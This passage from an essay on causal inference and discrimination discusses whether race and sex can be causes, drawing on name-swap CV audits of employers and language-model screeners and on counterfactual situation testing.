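The remaining objection, that the change is undefined, is the most serious of the three. The potential-outcomes framework requires a treatment to have no hidden versions that would lead to different outcomes. If "the drug" could mean 5 mg or 50 mg, there is no single Y_t(u) to compare with Y_c(u).

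The philosopher Lily Hu has an example about race, which Jessica Hullman, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem*, quotes at length. Jamal is a Black student with a grade-point average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart could be Greg, who has the same school and the same grades. It could be Greg1, at the same school, with grades adjusted for the gap between Black and white students there. Or it could be Greg2, who goes to the mostly white school nearby and whose grades reflect the national gap. Let's add an employer who never looks at race and interviews everyone above a cut-off:

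| Applicant | School | Grades | Cut-off 3.80 | Cut-off 3.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal | mostly Black | 3.70 | no | no |
| Greg | mostly Black | 3.70 | no | no |
| Greg1 | mostly Black | 3.90 | interview | interview |
| Greg2 | mostly white | 3.82 | interview | no |

With a cut-off of 3.85, being white would have made no difference to Jamal if we choose Greg or Greg2, but would have got him an interview if we choose Greg1. We could take a weighted average over the versions, but the probability of an interview would then equal the weight on Greg1, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Choosing these weights is much like choosing a backtracking conditional, except that someone who writes "do(race = white)" may not notice that they have made a choice.

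### Replies from defenders of race as a cause

Pearl rejects the requirement that causes be manipulable. In structural causal models, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can control it. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because losing weight through diet may affect mortality differently from losing it through exercise. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) means a minimal change that sets obesity to x and disturbs nothing else. Diet and exercise are imperfect ways of making that change, and their side effects are not effects of obesity. Similarly, nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet we still talk about how tyre pressure affects a ride.

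Pearl also shows how the effect of a variable can be useful when no one can set that variable directly. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019), a feasible intervention I changes X by a, and each unit of X changes Y by b, so I changes Y by ab through X. Suppose that believing an applicant is Black makes a recruiter 3 percentage points less likely to offer an interview, and that deleting names from applications prevents 60% of those beliefs. Deleting names should then raise Black applicants' chances by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. If a trial found a rise of 5 points, most of it must have come about in some other way. We can therefore test predictions based on the effect of recruiters' beliefs, even though nobody can set those beliefs directly.

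This is a good answer to the complaint about practical impossibility. Pearl's comparison with smoking, which *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) repeats, is less helpful. No government can stop everyone smoking, but individual smokers quit all the time, and we know what quitting involves. Holland noted that researchers answered doubts about whether smoking caused cancer partly by pointing to people who had stopped.

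Pearl's reply only partly answers the complaint about undefined changes. Given a causal graph, the three Gregs correspond to different questions. The first shows the direct effect of race, with school and grades held fixed, while the other two let race affect grades alone or both grades and school. Once we have a graph and a question, there is one answer. But Pearl also says that obesity should ideally be represented by a list of many factors rather than a single body-mass index. Race would need a similar list, and someone would have to decide whether Jamal's school belongs on it or is an effect of race.

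Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour put their position in the title of a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. As the mouse experiment suggests, the case is easier to make for sex than for race, because we can imagine a fairly specific biological change. But changing a woman's sex at conception would also change her whole upbringing. If she wants to know whether a recruiter turned her down for being a woman, she needs to imagine a much later and smaller change.

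*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) divides the argument that race is not a cause into steps and disputes two of them. Defenders of the argument claim that a person's race is a necessary property, so statements about what would have happened had the person been of another race are at best trivially true. They infer that the individual effect of race is undefined. Since they also hold that every cause must have a defined individual effect, they conclude that race is not a cause.

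Marcellesi first disputes the claim that every cause must have a defined individual effect. A pupil's achievement in primary school plainly affects which secondary schools they can get into, but Holland said it can't cause their choice of school, because achievement is an attribute. It seems better to conclude that the framework misses some causes. That may well be right about the word "cause", but it doesn't help anyone calculate counterfactual fairness, which requires the effect to be defined.

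Marcellesi also disputes the claim that race is a necessary property. On Marcellesi's reading, Holland and his allies infer this from the lack of any possible experiment on race, but something can be possible even if no experiment would bring it about. Such an experiment may also be possible. If race depends on biological and environmental factors, researchers could assign both at random 30 days after conception, using genetic engineering to set the biological factors and swapping embryos between mothers to set the environmental ones. This would be monstrous and is far beyond present technology, but it would not break any law of nature. Marcellesi concedes that the experiment would not assign race if race depends on who someone's biological parents are.

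Moving an embryo to a majority family also changes the child's wealth and schooling. In the family example, the man would have got the job if he had had a different family, but not if only the way others classified him had changed. So the thought experiment shows that, on some views of race, a person could have had another race, but it doesn't isolate the change that matters for a claim against an employer.

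James Woodward's definition of intervention explains what goes wrong. An intervention on X with respect to Y has to override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. Swapping embryos fails as an intervention on how others classify the man, because the new family's money affects his score by another route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes that philosophers have often complained that theories of this kind tie causation too closely to what people can do. Woodward's definition doesn't mention human beings, so he can reply that the moon causes the tides because they would be different if something moved it, even though we can't.

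Despite this permissive notion of possibility, Woodward (2026) argues in *Race as a Cause* that when we can't manipulate a property, claims about its effects are often unclear. "Race causes poverty" commits us to counterfactuals that we don't know how to assess, with ambiguous interventions and failures of modularity. Woodward would replace it with claims about the specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage a racial group, and insists that these claims are causal. This seems the most sensible of the positions above. Courts and auditors are usually concerned with a particular decision, so they would lose very little by adopting it.

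### Changing something other than race

Several researchers had already proposed changing something other than the characteristic itself. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) replaces an applicant's race with the decision-maker's perception of it. The treatment occurs when the recruiter first perceives the applicant's race, and everything fixed before then stays the same. In Hu's example this selects the first Greg, because Jamal's school and grades were settled before the recruiter opened his application. It also handles the earlier case of the white man whom an employer rejected because his name sounded African.

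Holding everything before the recruiter's first impression constant also hides any earlier discrimination. If Jamal's teachers marked him down because he is Black, a study of the recruiter will not detect it, because the teachers perceived his race separately and at an earlier time.

Marcellesi has three objections to the proposal. First, it is ad hoc, because nobody says that perceptions of work experience, rather than experience itself, affect wages. Perhaps they should, since a recruiter who has only a CV can't respond to experience that isn't on it. Second, a wage gap across a whole economy involves thousands of employers, and it is unclear whose perceptions count. Greiner and Rubin admit this difficulty, which limits their approach to decisions with an identifiable decision-maker. Third, an employer who judges race by skin color will mistreat some people outside the group and spare some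 within it, so Marcellesi doubts that this is really racial discrimination. This distinction matters less to a court than to a philosopher, because Title VII covers color as well as race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise another question in the title of *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*. A recruiter who reads the name "Jamal" might think only "Black", or might also picture a neighborhood, a school and a way of speaking. Someone who wants to change only the perception of race has to decide which of these thoughts are part of that perception.

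In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", with separable elements such as skin color, dialect, neighborhood and name. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, present this approach as a way to study seemingly immutable characteristics. Researchers can expose people to one racial cue and measure their response, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. For example, a study might compare the sentences given to lighter- and darker-skinned Black defendants.

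The idea has a mathematical form in Suk and Lyu (2026), *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*. In the 1980s, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, included a maths question about basketball that about 27% more boys than girls answered correctly. Suk and Lyu think it ambiguous to ask how a girl would have answered if she had been a boy, so they ask how she would have answered with the exposure to sport that is typical of boys. In general, they split a characteristic A into parts A_Y and A_D that act on the outcome by different routes. The separable direct effect, with the second part held at a_D, is:

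E[Y(A_Y = 1, A_D = a_D)] − E[Y(A_Y = 0, A_D = a_D)]

Each part must be something we could meaningfully change, but A itself need not be. In the basic version of this method, however, both parts always equal A in the observed data, so nobody has one without the other, just as nobody in the segregated town had a minority race and a majority postcode. Researchers therefore need an experiment or further assumptions to find out what each part does. The effects of the parts also may not add up to the effect of the whole bundle. For instance, a recruiter might react to an accent only when the applicant also has a certain name.

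VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) consider interventions on social conditions instead of race. They ask how much of a racial gap would remain if the groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status. Suppose that 20% of minority members and 30% of majority members from poorer families get a certain job, compared with 40% and 50% of those from richer families. Three quarters of minority families are poorer, compared with a quarter of majority families, so 25% of the minority and 45% of the majority get the job overall. If minority families had the same mix of incomes as majority families, 35% of the minority would get the job, which would halve the 20-point gap.

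That is a definite answer about something a government could at least try to change. It is right only if giving a poorer family more money would give its children the chances that richer families' children now have, and it doesn't explain the other 10 points. The commentary *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* goes further and recommends asking about interventions on racism, which don't have the specification problems of interventions on race.

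Weinberger (2022), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, suggests that experimenters manipulate signals of race, which Suk and Lyu define as variables that reliably track it. A name is one example. Weinberger argues that causal facts alone don't determine whether something counts as a signal for race, because this also depends on how discrimination works in a society and why it is wrong.

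A commenter on Hullman's post gives the example of an employer who bans afros and other high-volume hairstyles for all employees, so a white employee with an afro gets the same warning as a Black one. Changing the employee's race but not their hair leaves the warning in place, while treating the hairstyle as a signal of race and changing it removes the warning. We can't decide which test to use by measuring how hairstyle and race are correlated. The commenter thinks the policy discriminates because it burdens Black employees more.

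### Identical CVs with different names

In a CV experiment, researchers send employers made-up applications and vary the names at random. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) accepts Holland's point that researchers can't randomly assign race, and concludes that they need a framework for translating experimental results into statements about discrimination. Researchers can get such a framework by treating the experiment as an intervention on employers' perceptions of race, or on signals of race such as names.

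The best-known experiment is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent 4,870 CVs in response to job adverts in Boston and Chicago, half with names common among white people and half with names common among Black people. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group (about one in 10) and 6.45% of the second (about one in 15).

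Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance that an employer contacted the applicant by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

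Random assignment makes these good measurements of what the names did. Whether they measure the effect of perceived race depends on what else a name tells an employer. The callback rates for individual names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment differed widely:

| Name | Group | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brad | white | 15.9% |
| Emily | white | 7.9% |
| Greg | white | 7.8% |
| Ebony | Black | 9.6% |
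| Jamal | Black | 6.6% |
| Lakisha | Black | 5.5% |
| Aisha | Black | 2.2% |

An applicant would lose 2.4 points if her name were changed from Emily to Lakisha, but gain 1.7 if it were changed to Ebony. Some of this is noise, because some names appeared on few CVs (Brad was on only 63), so the averages are much more reliable than any single pair of names. Still, "the effect of a Black name" has several versions, the same problem that arose with Jamal's three white counterparts.

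Social class is the most obvious thing a name might signal besides race. In a 2017 survey experiment, *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked people which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to think of names like DaShawn and Tanisha, which are common among the children of less educated Black mothers, as Black than names like Jalen and Nia, which are common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. So the names that signal race most clearly may also signal a poorer background. Bertrand and Mullainathan had considered this possibility and found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names.

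An experimenter can separate the effects of race and class by varying both. Suppose employers call back 12% of applicants with upper-class white names, 10% with working-class white names, 9% with upper-class Black names and 7% with working-class Black names. A study that compared only the first group with the last would report a racial gap of 5 percentage points, although 2 of those points came from class. Varying both separates the effects only if employers infer class from names in the same way for both races, which the experimenter would have to test separately.

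For some purposes, it may not matter whether race itself can be intervened on. Another example from the comments on Hullman's post is an employer who accepts every Jake and rejects every Jamal, whether the applicant is Black or white. If the employer dislikes the name because it sounds Black, a white Jamal has the same complaint as the white man in the notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, even though one could say that the employer discriminates by name and not by race. A name-swap experiment detects exactly the treatment he received.

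### Swapping names in language models

Auditors now run the same experiment on language models that screen applications. Holland observed that we may be confident of both potential outcomes of flicking a light switch, because we can try it both ways and the room stays the same. A recruiter will remember a CV they have already seen, but an auditor can give a model the same CV under two names, in separate sessions with identical settings, and observe both scores, repeating each version many times if the model's answers vary at random. The auditor can therefore measure the correlation between the potential scores under the two names, whereas Silva showed that the corresponding correlation for race itself can't be measured.

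In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. If hiring required a fixed minimum score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

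Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. When rates differed, the models favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

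The two studies' results agree for women but not for Black men. The studies used different models and instructions, and Karvonen and Marks's results show how much the instructions matter. A company that buys a screening system therefore can't infer from either study which groups its own system favors. To find out, it would have to swap names while using its own prompt and job description.

It would also have to look beyond names. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from details such as the college someone attended, and became biased even when the CV gave no other sign of race. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Weinberger's question is difficult to answer for a college, because a college may be both a signal of race and a real qualification. If an auditor replaces a historically Black college with one that is not and the score changes, the model may have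 responded to race, to the college's reputation or to both.

To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks identified directions in the models' activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a CV) that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralized them. This usually brought the difference in interview rates below 1%, and always below 2.5%. Neutralizing a race direction is closer to an intervention on perceived race than a name swap is, because it acts on what the model has inferred from the whole CV, though it can't be done to a human recruiter. However, they found the directions using a simple set of artificial examples. If the racial cues in such examples also suggest class, neutralizing a race direction may also remove some of what the model has inferred about class.

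## Social construction and the demand for separable causes

Anyone who tries to neutralize race in a language model while leaving social class alone assumes that the two can be separated. Interventional counterfactuals always rest on an assumption of this kind, called modularity. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that modularity is false for race and gender, because many things that a causal graph shows as effects of race are part of what race is.

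### What do(A = a) takes for granted

A causal model is modular if we can change any one of its mechanisms without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use the Berkeley admissions case to explain where this matters. Leaving out the exogenous variables, a simple model of the case has two equations:

- department = f(sex)
- admission = g(sex, department)

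Under do(sex = male), we set a woman's sex to male and solve both equations, assuming that f and g would stay the same. To find the direct effect of sex among applicants to maths, we compare do(sex = male, department = maths) with do(sex = female, department = maths). Here we also assume that sex and department can take any combination of values, and that g still holds after we cut the link from sex to department.

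The general formula for an intervention relies on the same assumption. If the exogenous variables are independent of one another, the probability of a full set of values v for the other variables is:

P(v | do(A = a)) = product of P(vᵢ | causes of vᵢ) over every variable except A

with A = a wherever A is one of the causes. Each factor on the right comes from the world as it is. Without modularity, we couldn't carry those factors over to the imagined world.

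Some sets of variables violate modularity by definition, so no experiment could fix the problem. One example is the set from *Bostock*: a person's sex, the sex they are attracted to and whether they are gay.

A cause comes before its effect, and either can exist without the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann contrast this with constitution, the relation between a thing and what makes it up at a single moment. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. Removing one hydrogen atom doesn't show us how water behaves with less hydrogen, because what remains is not water. People easily confuse the two relations because we use both to answer "why" questions. John may be Catholic because his parents raised him in the Church, which is causation, or because he accepts its teaching and takes part in its practices, which is constitution.

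### The argument in four steps

Mossé and colleagues set out the critics' argument in order to answer it. In outline, it goes:

1. An employer directly discriminates against someone by race only if her race causes the employer to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a structural causal model only if we can change it separately from the other variables.
3. Race is socially constructed, so features that the model shows as separate from race, such as names and schooling, partly make it up.
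4. We therefore can't change race separately from those features, and the model misdescribes discrimination.

An early version of the argument appeared in a blog post about policing, *Detecting Discrimination In Policing (Or, The Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking…)* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2015). *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) presents it in full. Its title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. The sketch works like a CV experiment, because the person stays the same and only the signs of race change.

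Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experimenters can change the signs of race, such as skin color or a name, so her objection differs from Holland's that nobody can manipulate race. She objects that the experimenter has to treat race as nothing more than those signs. On the constructivist view, slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregated housing created racial categories and gave the signs their meaning. If the signs also shape how people interpret everything else about a person, then two applicants who "differ only in race" are not otherwise identical.

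The article opens with a court case in which a judge treated race as something people can see. In 2012 the U.S. government sued a North Carolina sheriff for allegedly targeting Hispanic drivers. The judge, who ruled against the government in 2015, excluded a study of traffic violations because its observers had no objective standard for deciding who looked Hispanic, but his reasoning implied that identifying Black drivers didn't pose the same problem.

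Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts, such as cruelty, that both describe and evaluate. To decide whether an act is discriminatory, we need an account of the social meanings that make up the category and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings. A causal effect alone isn't enough to decide this. For example, a film director who casts only women as Marie Curie makes sex a cause of who gets the part, but few people would object. This part of the argument holds on any view of what race or sex is.

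The objection to modularity requires that someone's school or neighborhood be part of their race. The history of slavery and segregation doesn't yet show that, though it explains how societies came to sort people by race.

### Whether social facts are part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann try to close this gap with an example about religion. Suppose a causal graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, believing in papal infallibility and believing in the resurrection. If the graph is modular, we can send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass and leave every other arrow in place. In the model, Catholicism would still be the same religion with the same other effects, which is absurd. Individual Catholics can skip Mass or reject the Pope, but their claim is about what the category means in society.

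Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works in the same way. A causal graph of the Berkeley case shows the choice of department as an effect of sex. They object that the association between men and maths is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society.

This matters for the earlier made-up university, where we calculated that 40% of women would get in if they applied to the departments in the same proportions as men. We assumed that women would still face the ten-point penalty in each department. But if women had always applied to maths as often as men, professors might not think of maths as a male subject, and the penalty might be smaller or absent.

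That is a good reason to distrust the 40% as a forecast of a reform's effect. It is a weaker objection to one applicant's claim, because changing her application doesn't change what anyone thinks of maths. A causal modeller could also handle the problem without appealing to constitution, by adding variables for feedback over time, in which this year's applications affect professors' beliefs and those beliefs affect next year's admissions.

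In their other argument, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the distinctive wrong that discrimination law addresses. It would be if people with attached earlobes were widely thought unsuited to maths and had worse prospects as a result. They infer that the groups we worry about must consist of social arrangements as well as bodily traits.

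The case does show that the wrongness of the act depends on social facts, but those facts could be background conditions rather than parts of the category. For example, firing pregnant workers is a more serious wrong because employers have done it for so long, yet that history is not part of what pregnancy is.

Step 3 depends on which kind of social construction one accepts. Mossé and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" constructionism. On a thin view, society gave race its importance, but a person's race consists only of appearance and ancestry. On a thick view, a person's race also includes social facts about them. The philosopher Charles Mills, for example, lists seven criteria that include culture, experience and how other people understand someone's ancestry.

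A thin constructionist can accept all of Kohler-Hausmann's history and still reject step 3, because on a thin view names and schools are separate from race. Thin views have trouble with people who pass as members of another race, and with people whose racial category changes when they move abroad. Thick views have the opposite problem, because they seem to let a white student change race by enrolling at a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can contribute to someone's race without being enough to change it.

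### Holding one feature fixed

In 2020, while *Bostock* was before the Supreme Court, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman applied the objection to the but-for test in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*. They argue that neither side's hypothetical changed sex alone. Suppose an employer fires a man for wearing a dress. If we imagine him as a woman in the same dress, wearing it follows a social norm instead of breaking one. To keep the norm-breaking fixed, we have to change the clothes.

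The employers' lawyers made the second choice. They said that a man who uses the women's shower should be compared with a woman who uses the men's shower. Dembroff and colleagues conclude that people choose the comparison according to what they already think an employer may punish.

They would ask instead whether social expectations about the sexes explain the decision, and then use a moral theory to decide whether it was wrongful. The songs in their title illustrate the role of social expectations. When Taylor Swift sings that people would question her success less if she were a man, what people expect of men explains the difference, and male anatomy alone would not.

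Their criticism of the but-for test is sound, but their replacement makes legal disputes harder to resolve. Under it, an employer and an employee who disagree about morality will also disagree about the verdict. Under the but-for test, once a court has told them what to hold fixed, they can at least settle the remaining questions with evidence.

The same difficulty arises with race and education. Mossé and colleagues use the example of Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. Suppose an auditor sends out CVs with two names and two universities, and employers respond at these made-up rates:

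| Name | University | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal | Howard | 7% |
| Greg | Howard | 11% |
| Jamal | mostly white university | 9% |
| Greg | mostly white university | 10% |

Changing Jamal to Greg raises the rate by 4 points if both went to Howard, but by only 1 point if both went to the other university. Perhaps recruiters assume a white Howard graduate is unusually open-minded but don't assume this about a Black one. If so, changing the name also changes what they infer from "Howard".

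A causal modeller would call this an interaction, and the auditor can measure it because all four CVs exist. But the table doesn't show which difference is the effect of race. If the university is separate from race, the effect for Jamal from Howard is 4 points. If the university is part of race, we should change both name and university, and the effect is 3 points. Mossé and colleagues add that an interaction term doesn't answer the critics, because it assumes that name and university can vary separately from race.

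According to Mossé and colleagues, Hu (2024) summarizes evidence that something like this happens in practice. Once people perceive someone's race, even just from a name, they interpret the person's university, home town and work experience differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) discuss the proposal to study perceived race instead of race itself. They point out that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the American legal term for treating someone worse because of race, so these studies could establish or discredit claims in court. The earlier question of which thoughts belong to the perception of race therefore also matters in law.

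### Theories of race and similar worlds

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the criticism beyond causal models. They ask which theory of race would let us imagine someone's race changed, and consider three. Racial skeptics say that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists, on their account, keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and the concept can't vary separately from that purpose. That leaves the theory that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

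The argument moves too quickly past constructivism. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, who is cited in the argument, defines races as groups marked by ancestry and appearance and placed in a social hierarchy. We can imagine a person who doesn't meet those conditions. Doing so may require changing many facts about her life at once, but it doesn't commit us to a biological theory of race.

They are more persuasive about how we choose an imagined world. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000, but says it would have approved her at $60,000. Would she have got the mortgage if she had not been Latina? In one imagined world, she isn't Latina but still earns $40,000, and the lender refuses. In another, she also has the upbringing of a typical white woman and earns $60,000, and the lender approves. The first world is closer to ours in Nora's income, and the second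 is closer in how ethnicity and income usually go together.

Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that Lewis's ranking of possible worlds can settle such cases. Lewis could place the small miracle just before Nixon pressed the button, but if being Latina is a matter of ancestry, no small event shortly before the mortgage application could change whether Nora is Latina. The actual and counterfactual histories would have to separate before her birth, and her life could then have gone in countless ways. Causal models replace the ranking with a graph, but people with different experiences of society may draw different graphs.

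Counterfactual fairness updates everything that race affects in the model, so one of their complaints is mistaken. They describe it as assuming that everything else about a person stays the same when her race changes, which is true of a name swap. They also list questions for modellers to answer in advance, such as which theory of race the modellers have adopted, whom they consulted about it, and whether a different way of evaluating counterfactuals would change the result. These questions are useful even to someone who thinks that race can be a cause.

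### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues accept thick constructionism for the sake of argument and try to show that race can still be a cause. They reject the assumption, which they think both sides share, that race and the features that make it up must appear in the same causal model.

They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model of its behavior has crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, and a simpler model has only red and blue. An alignment is a function from values in the detailed model to values in the simpler one. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

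Any two models can have an alignment, so Mossé and colleagues also require causal consistency. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the simpler model. Suppose we repaint a crimson object cyan. The bird stops pecking, and the translation is that the object is blue and the bird doesn't peck. If we instead translate crimson as red and then change red to blue in the simpler model, we get the same result. For contrast, consider a second bird that pecks only at crimson:

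| Shade | Color | First bird | Second bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | red | pecks | pecks |
| Scarlet | red | pecks | doesn't peck |
| Cyan | blue | doesn't peck | doesn't peck |
| Turquoise | blue | doesn't peck | doesn't peck |

For the second bird, do(color = red) has no definite effect, so the simpler model fails. Huang and colleagues put two detailed states x₁ and x₂ in the same group when P(Y | do(x₁)) = P(Y | do(x₂)).

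Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. In a single graph with an arrow from color to shade, this would violate modularity. But modularity has to hold only within each model. When color and shade belong to separate models, we want them to change together, because they describe the same property at different levels of detail.

For race, the detailed model contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and family history, and a constructionist theory supplies the alignment. The intervention do(race = white) then means changing the detailed features to a combination that counts as white under that theory. The alignment must exclude the outcome, because otherwise race would partly consist of its own effect. Mossé and colleagues answer the objection that access to jobs is part of someone's racial position by arguing that the employer in an audit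 hasn't yet made the decision under study, so that decision can't already be part of the applicant's race.

Even if race consists of other features, it doesn't logically follow that race can't be a cause. Redness, for example, can make a bird peck even though every red object is a particular shade of red.

The four callback rates above all differ, so no two of the CVs meet the consistency condition for race exactly. Mossé and colleagues therefore allow approximate consistency, where the average effect within a group is close to almost all of the individual effects. Assigning race by name comes closer to meeting this condition than assigning it by university. When race is assigned by name, the rates are 7% and 9% for Black applicants and 11% and 10% for white applicants, each within one point of its group's average. When it is assigned by university, the two Howard rates are 7% and 11%, each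 two points from their average, although the groups' averages differ by only half a point.

Suppose, however, that an employer called back 5% of Black Howard graduates and 10% of everyone else. This would be serious racial discrimination, but race would have no uniform effect, because the employer calls back other Black applicants at the same rate as white ones. Mossé and colleagues say that a large mismatch suggests a mistake in the alignment. But here our theory of race could be correct, and the mismatch could arise because the employer discriminates against only some Black applicants. We could split the category into Black Howard graduates and other Black applicants, but an auditor would have to suspect this pattern already to know where to split it.

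They split a category themselves when they discuss *Bostock*. In their model, gender can have four values instead of two, with men and women each divided by whether they conform to gender norms. Having a male partner then makes a man nonconforming, so changing his partner's sex changes his gender under this definition. Someone who rejects the definition will still reject the conclusion.

### What the abstraction leaves open

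Mossé and colleagues don't claim that their framework determines what counts as discrimination. Someone must still choose which features make up race and which change in those features to test. Replacing Harvard with Howard may have a different effect from replacing Greg with Jamal. If the effects differ, someone must also decide how to combine them and how much inconsistency to tolerate.

An auditor must also choose which people to compare. An audit might send a man and a woman to job interviews with the same CV, both wearing skirts and make-up. The critics say that clothing is part of gender, so it should vary with gender. In a single graph, holding clothing fixed would imply that it is separate from gender, which is an odd assumption for a study of gendered dress codes. With the alignment, the auditor can treat clothing as part of gender and still give both people skirts, to compare a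 man who breaks the norm with a woman who follows it.

This freedom also covers unusual cases. If few real people named Jamal have the CV that an auditor wrote for a typical Greg, we may learn little about most Black applicants from the comparison. It is still worth making if we think the few people it describes deserve equal treatment.

The critics want to ask how things would be if the categories themselves were different. Mossé and colleagues argue that this is a causal question too. In their example, taken from Dembroff and colleagues, Oona's parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". We can ask whether they would let her watch it if she were an adult, or whether they would if society had different norms for children. To answer the second question, we change the alignment instead of Oona.

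They call the corresponding kinds of racial discrimination attribute discrimination and norm discrimination. Norm discrimination may cover too much. If race had always meant something different, nearly everyone's job, school and neighborhood might be different, so an employer could count as discriminating however carefully it had treated its applicants.

The philosopher Alexander Tolbert remains agnostic about whether race is a cause at all. Mossé and colleagues describe two of his reasons. One is positivity, the requirement that every combination of values we want to compare has some chance of occurring. Race and socioeconomic status are so closely linked that some combinations may hardly exist. If a dataset contains no Black applicants from rich families, it can't tell us how employers treat them. (An auditor can invent such applicants, but then faces the problem of unusual cases.)

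The other reason is that race may have such varied effects that it explains little. Researchers can investigate this worry using causal consistency. Huang, Tolbert and a third colleague describe it as an open empirical question whether race can be built up from detailed features while preserving their effects. Their method estimates how an outcome depends on people's features and then groups people with similar estimates. They extend a theorem showing that, apart from rare coincidences, people whose features predict the same outcome also belong in the same causal group. Researchers can therefore start with observational data and merge groups later.

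The method could produce groups that cut across race. That would be evidence that race is not a uniform cause of that outcome, but selective discrimination by employers would produce the same pattern, and the applicants they discriminated against would still have a complaint. Tolbert's worry therefore weakens broad claims such as "race lowers wages" more than it weakens a claim about what one employer did.

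### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, accept much of the criticism but still use interventions. They start from situation testing, in which an investigator compares how a decision-maker treats similar people from different groups. A 2011 version for datasets takes a woman whom a bank has refused, finds the women and the men whose finances are most like hers, and checks whether the bank refused more of the women.

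Alvarez and Ruggieri object that if gender has lowered a woman's income, men with the same income are not comparable to her. They still compare her with similar women, but they choose men who resemble her counterfactual male self. They call this "fairness given the difference", a phrase they credit to Kohler-Hausmann.

An illustration of the method uses 5,000 simulated loan applicants. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000, without considering gender. In the simulation, being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average. It also lowers the balance by $5,700 on average, partly because of the lower salary.

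A woman with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $210,000, so the bank refuses her. It also refuses men with the same finances. If we remove the average penalties, her male counterpart has a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $30,700. His total is $253,500, and the bank approves him.

The method then compares two groups of k people each. If p_c is the share of similar women whom the bank refused and p_t is the share of men like her counterpart whom it refused, the measure of discrimination is Δp = p_c − p_t. Suppose k = 15 and the bank refused 14 of the women and one of the men. Then Δp is about 0.87, and the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is:

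Δp − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) ÷ k] ≈ 0.72

This is above zero, so the difference is statistically significant.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also used the law school data described earlier, with an invented admissions rule based on the entry requirements of a top law school. The table shows how many people each method identified as possible victims of discrimination when k = 15. In the last row, the comparison groups also include the complainant and her counterpart.

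| Method | Loans, by gender | Law school, by race | Law school, by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 33 | 77 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 256 | 78 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 231 | 56 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, pair included | 420 | 286 | 99 |

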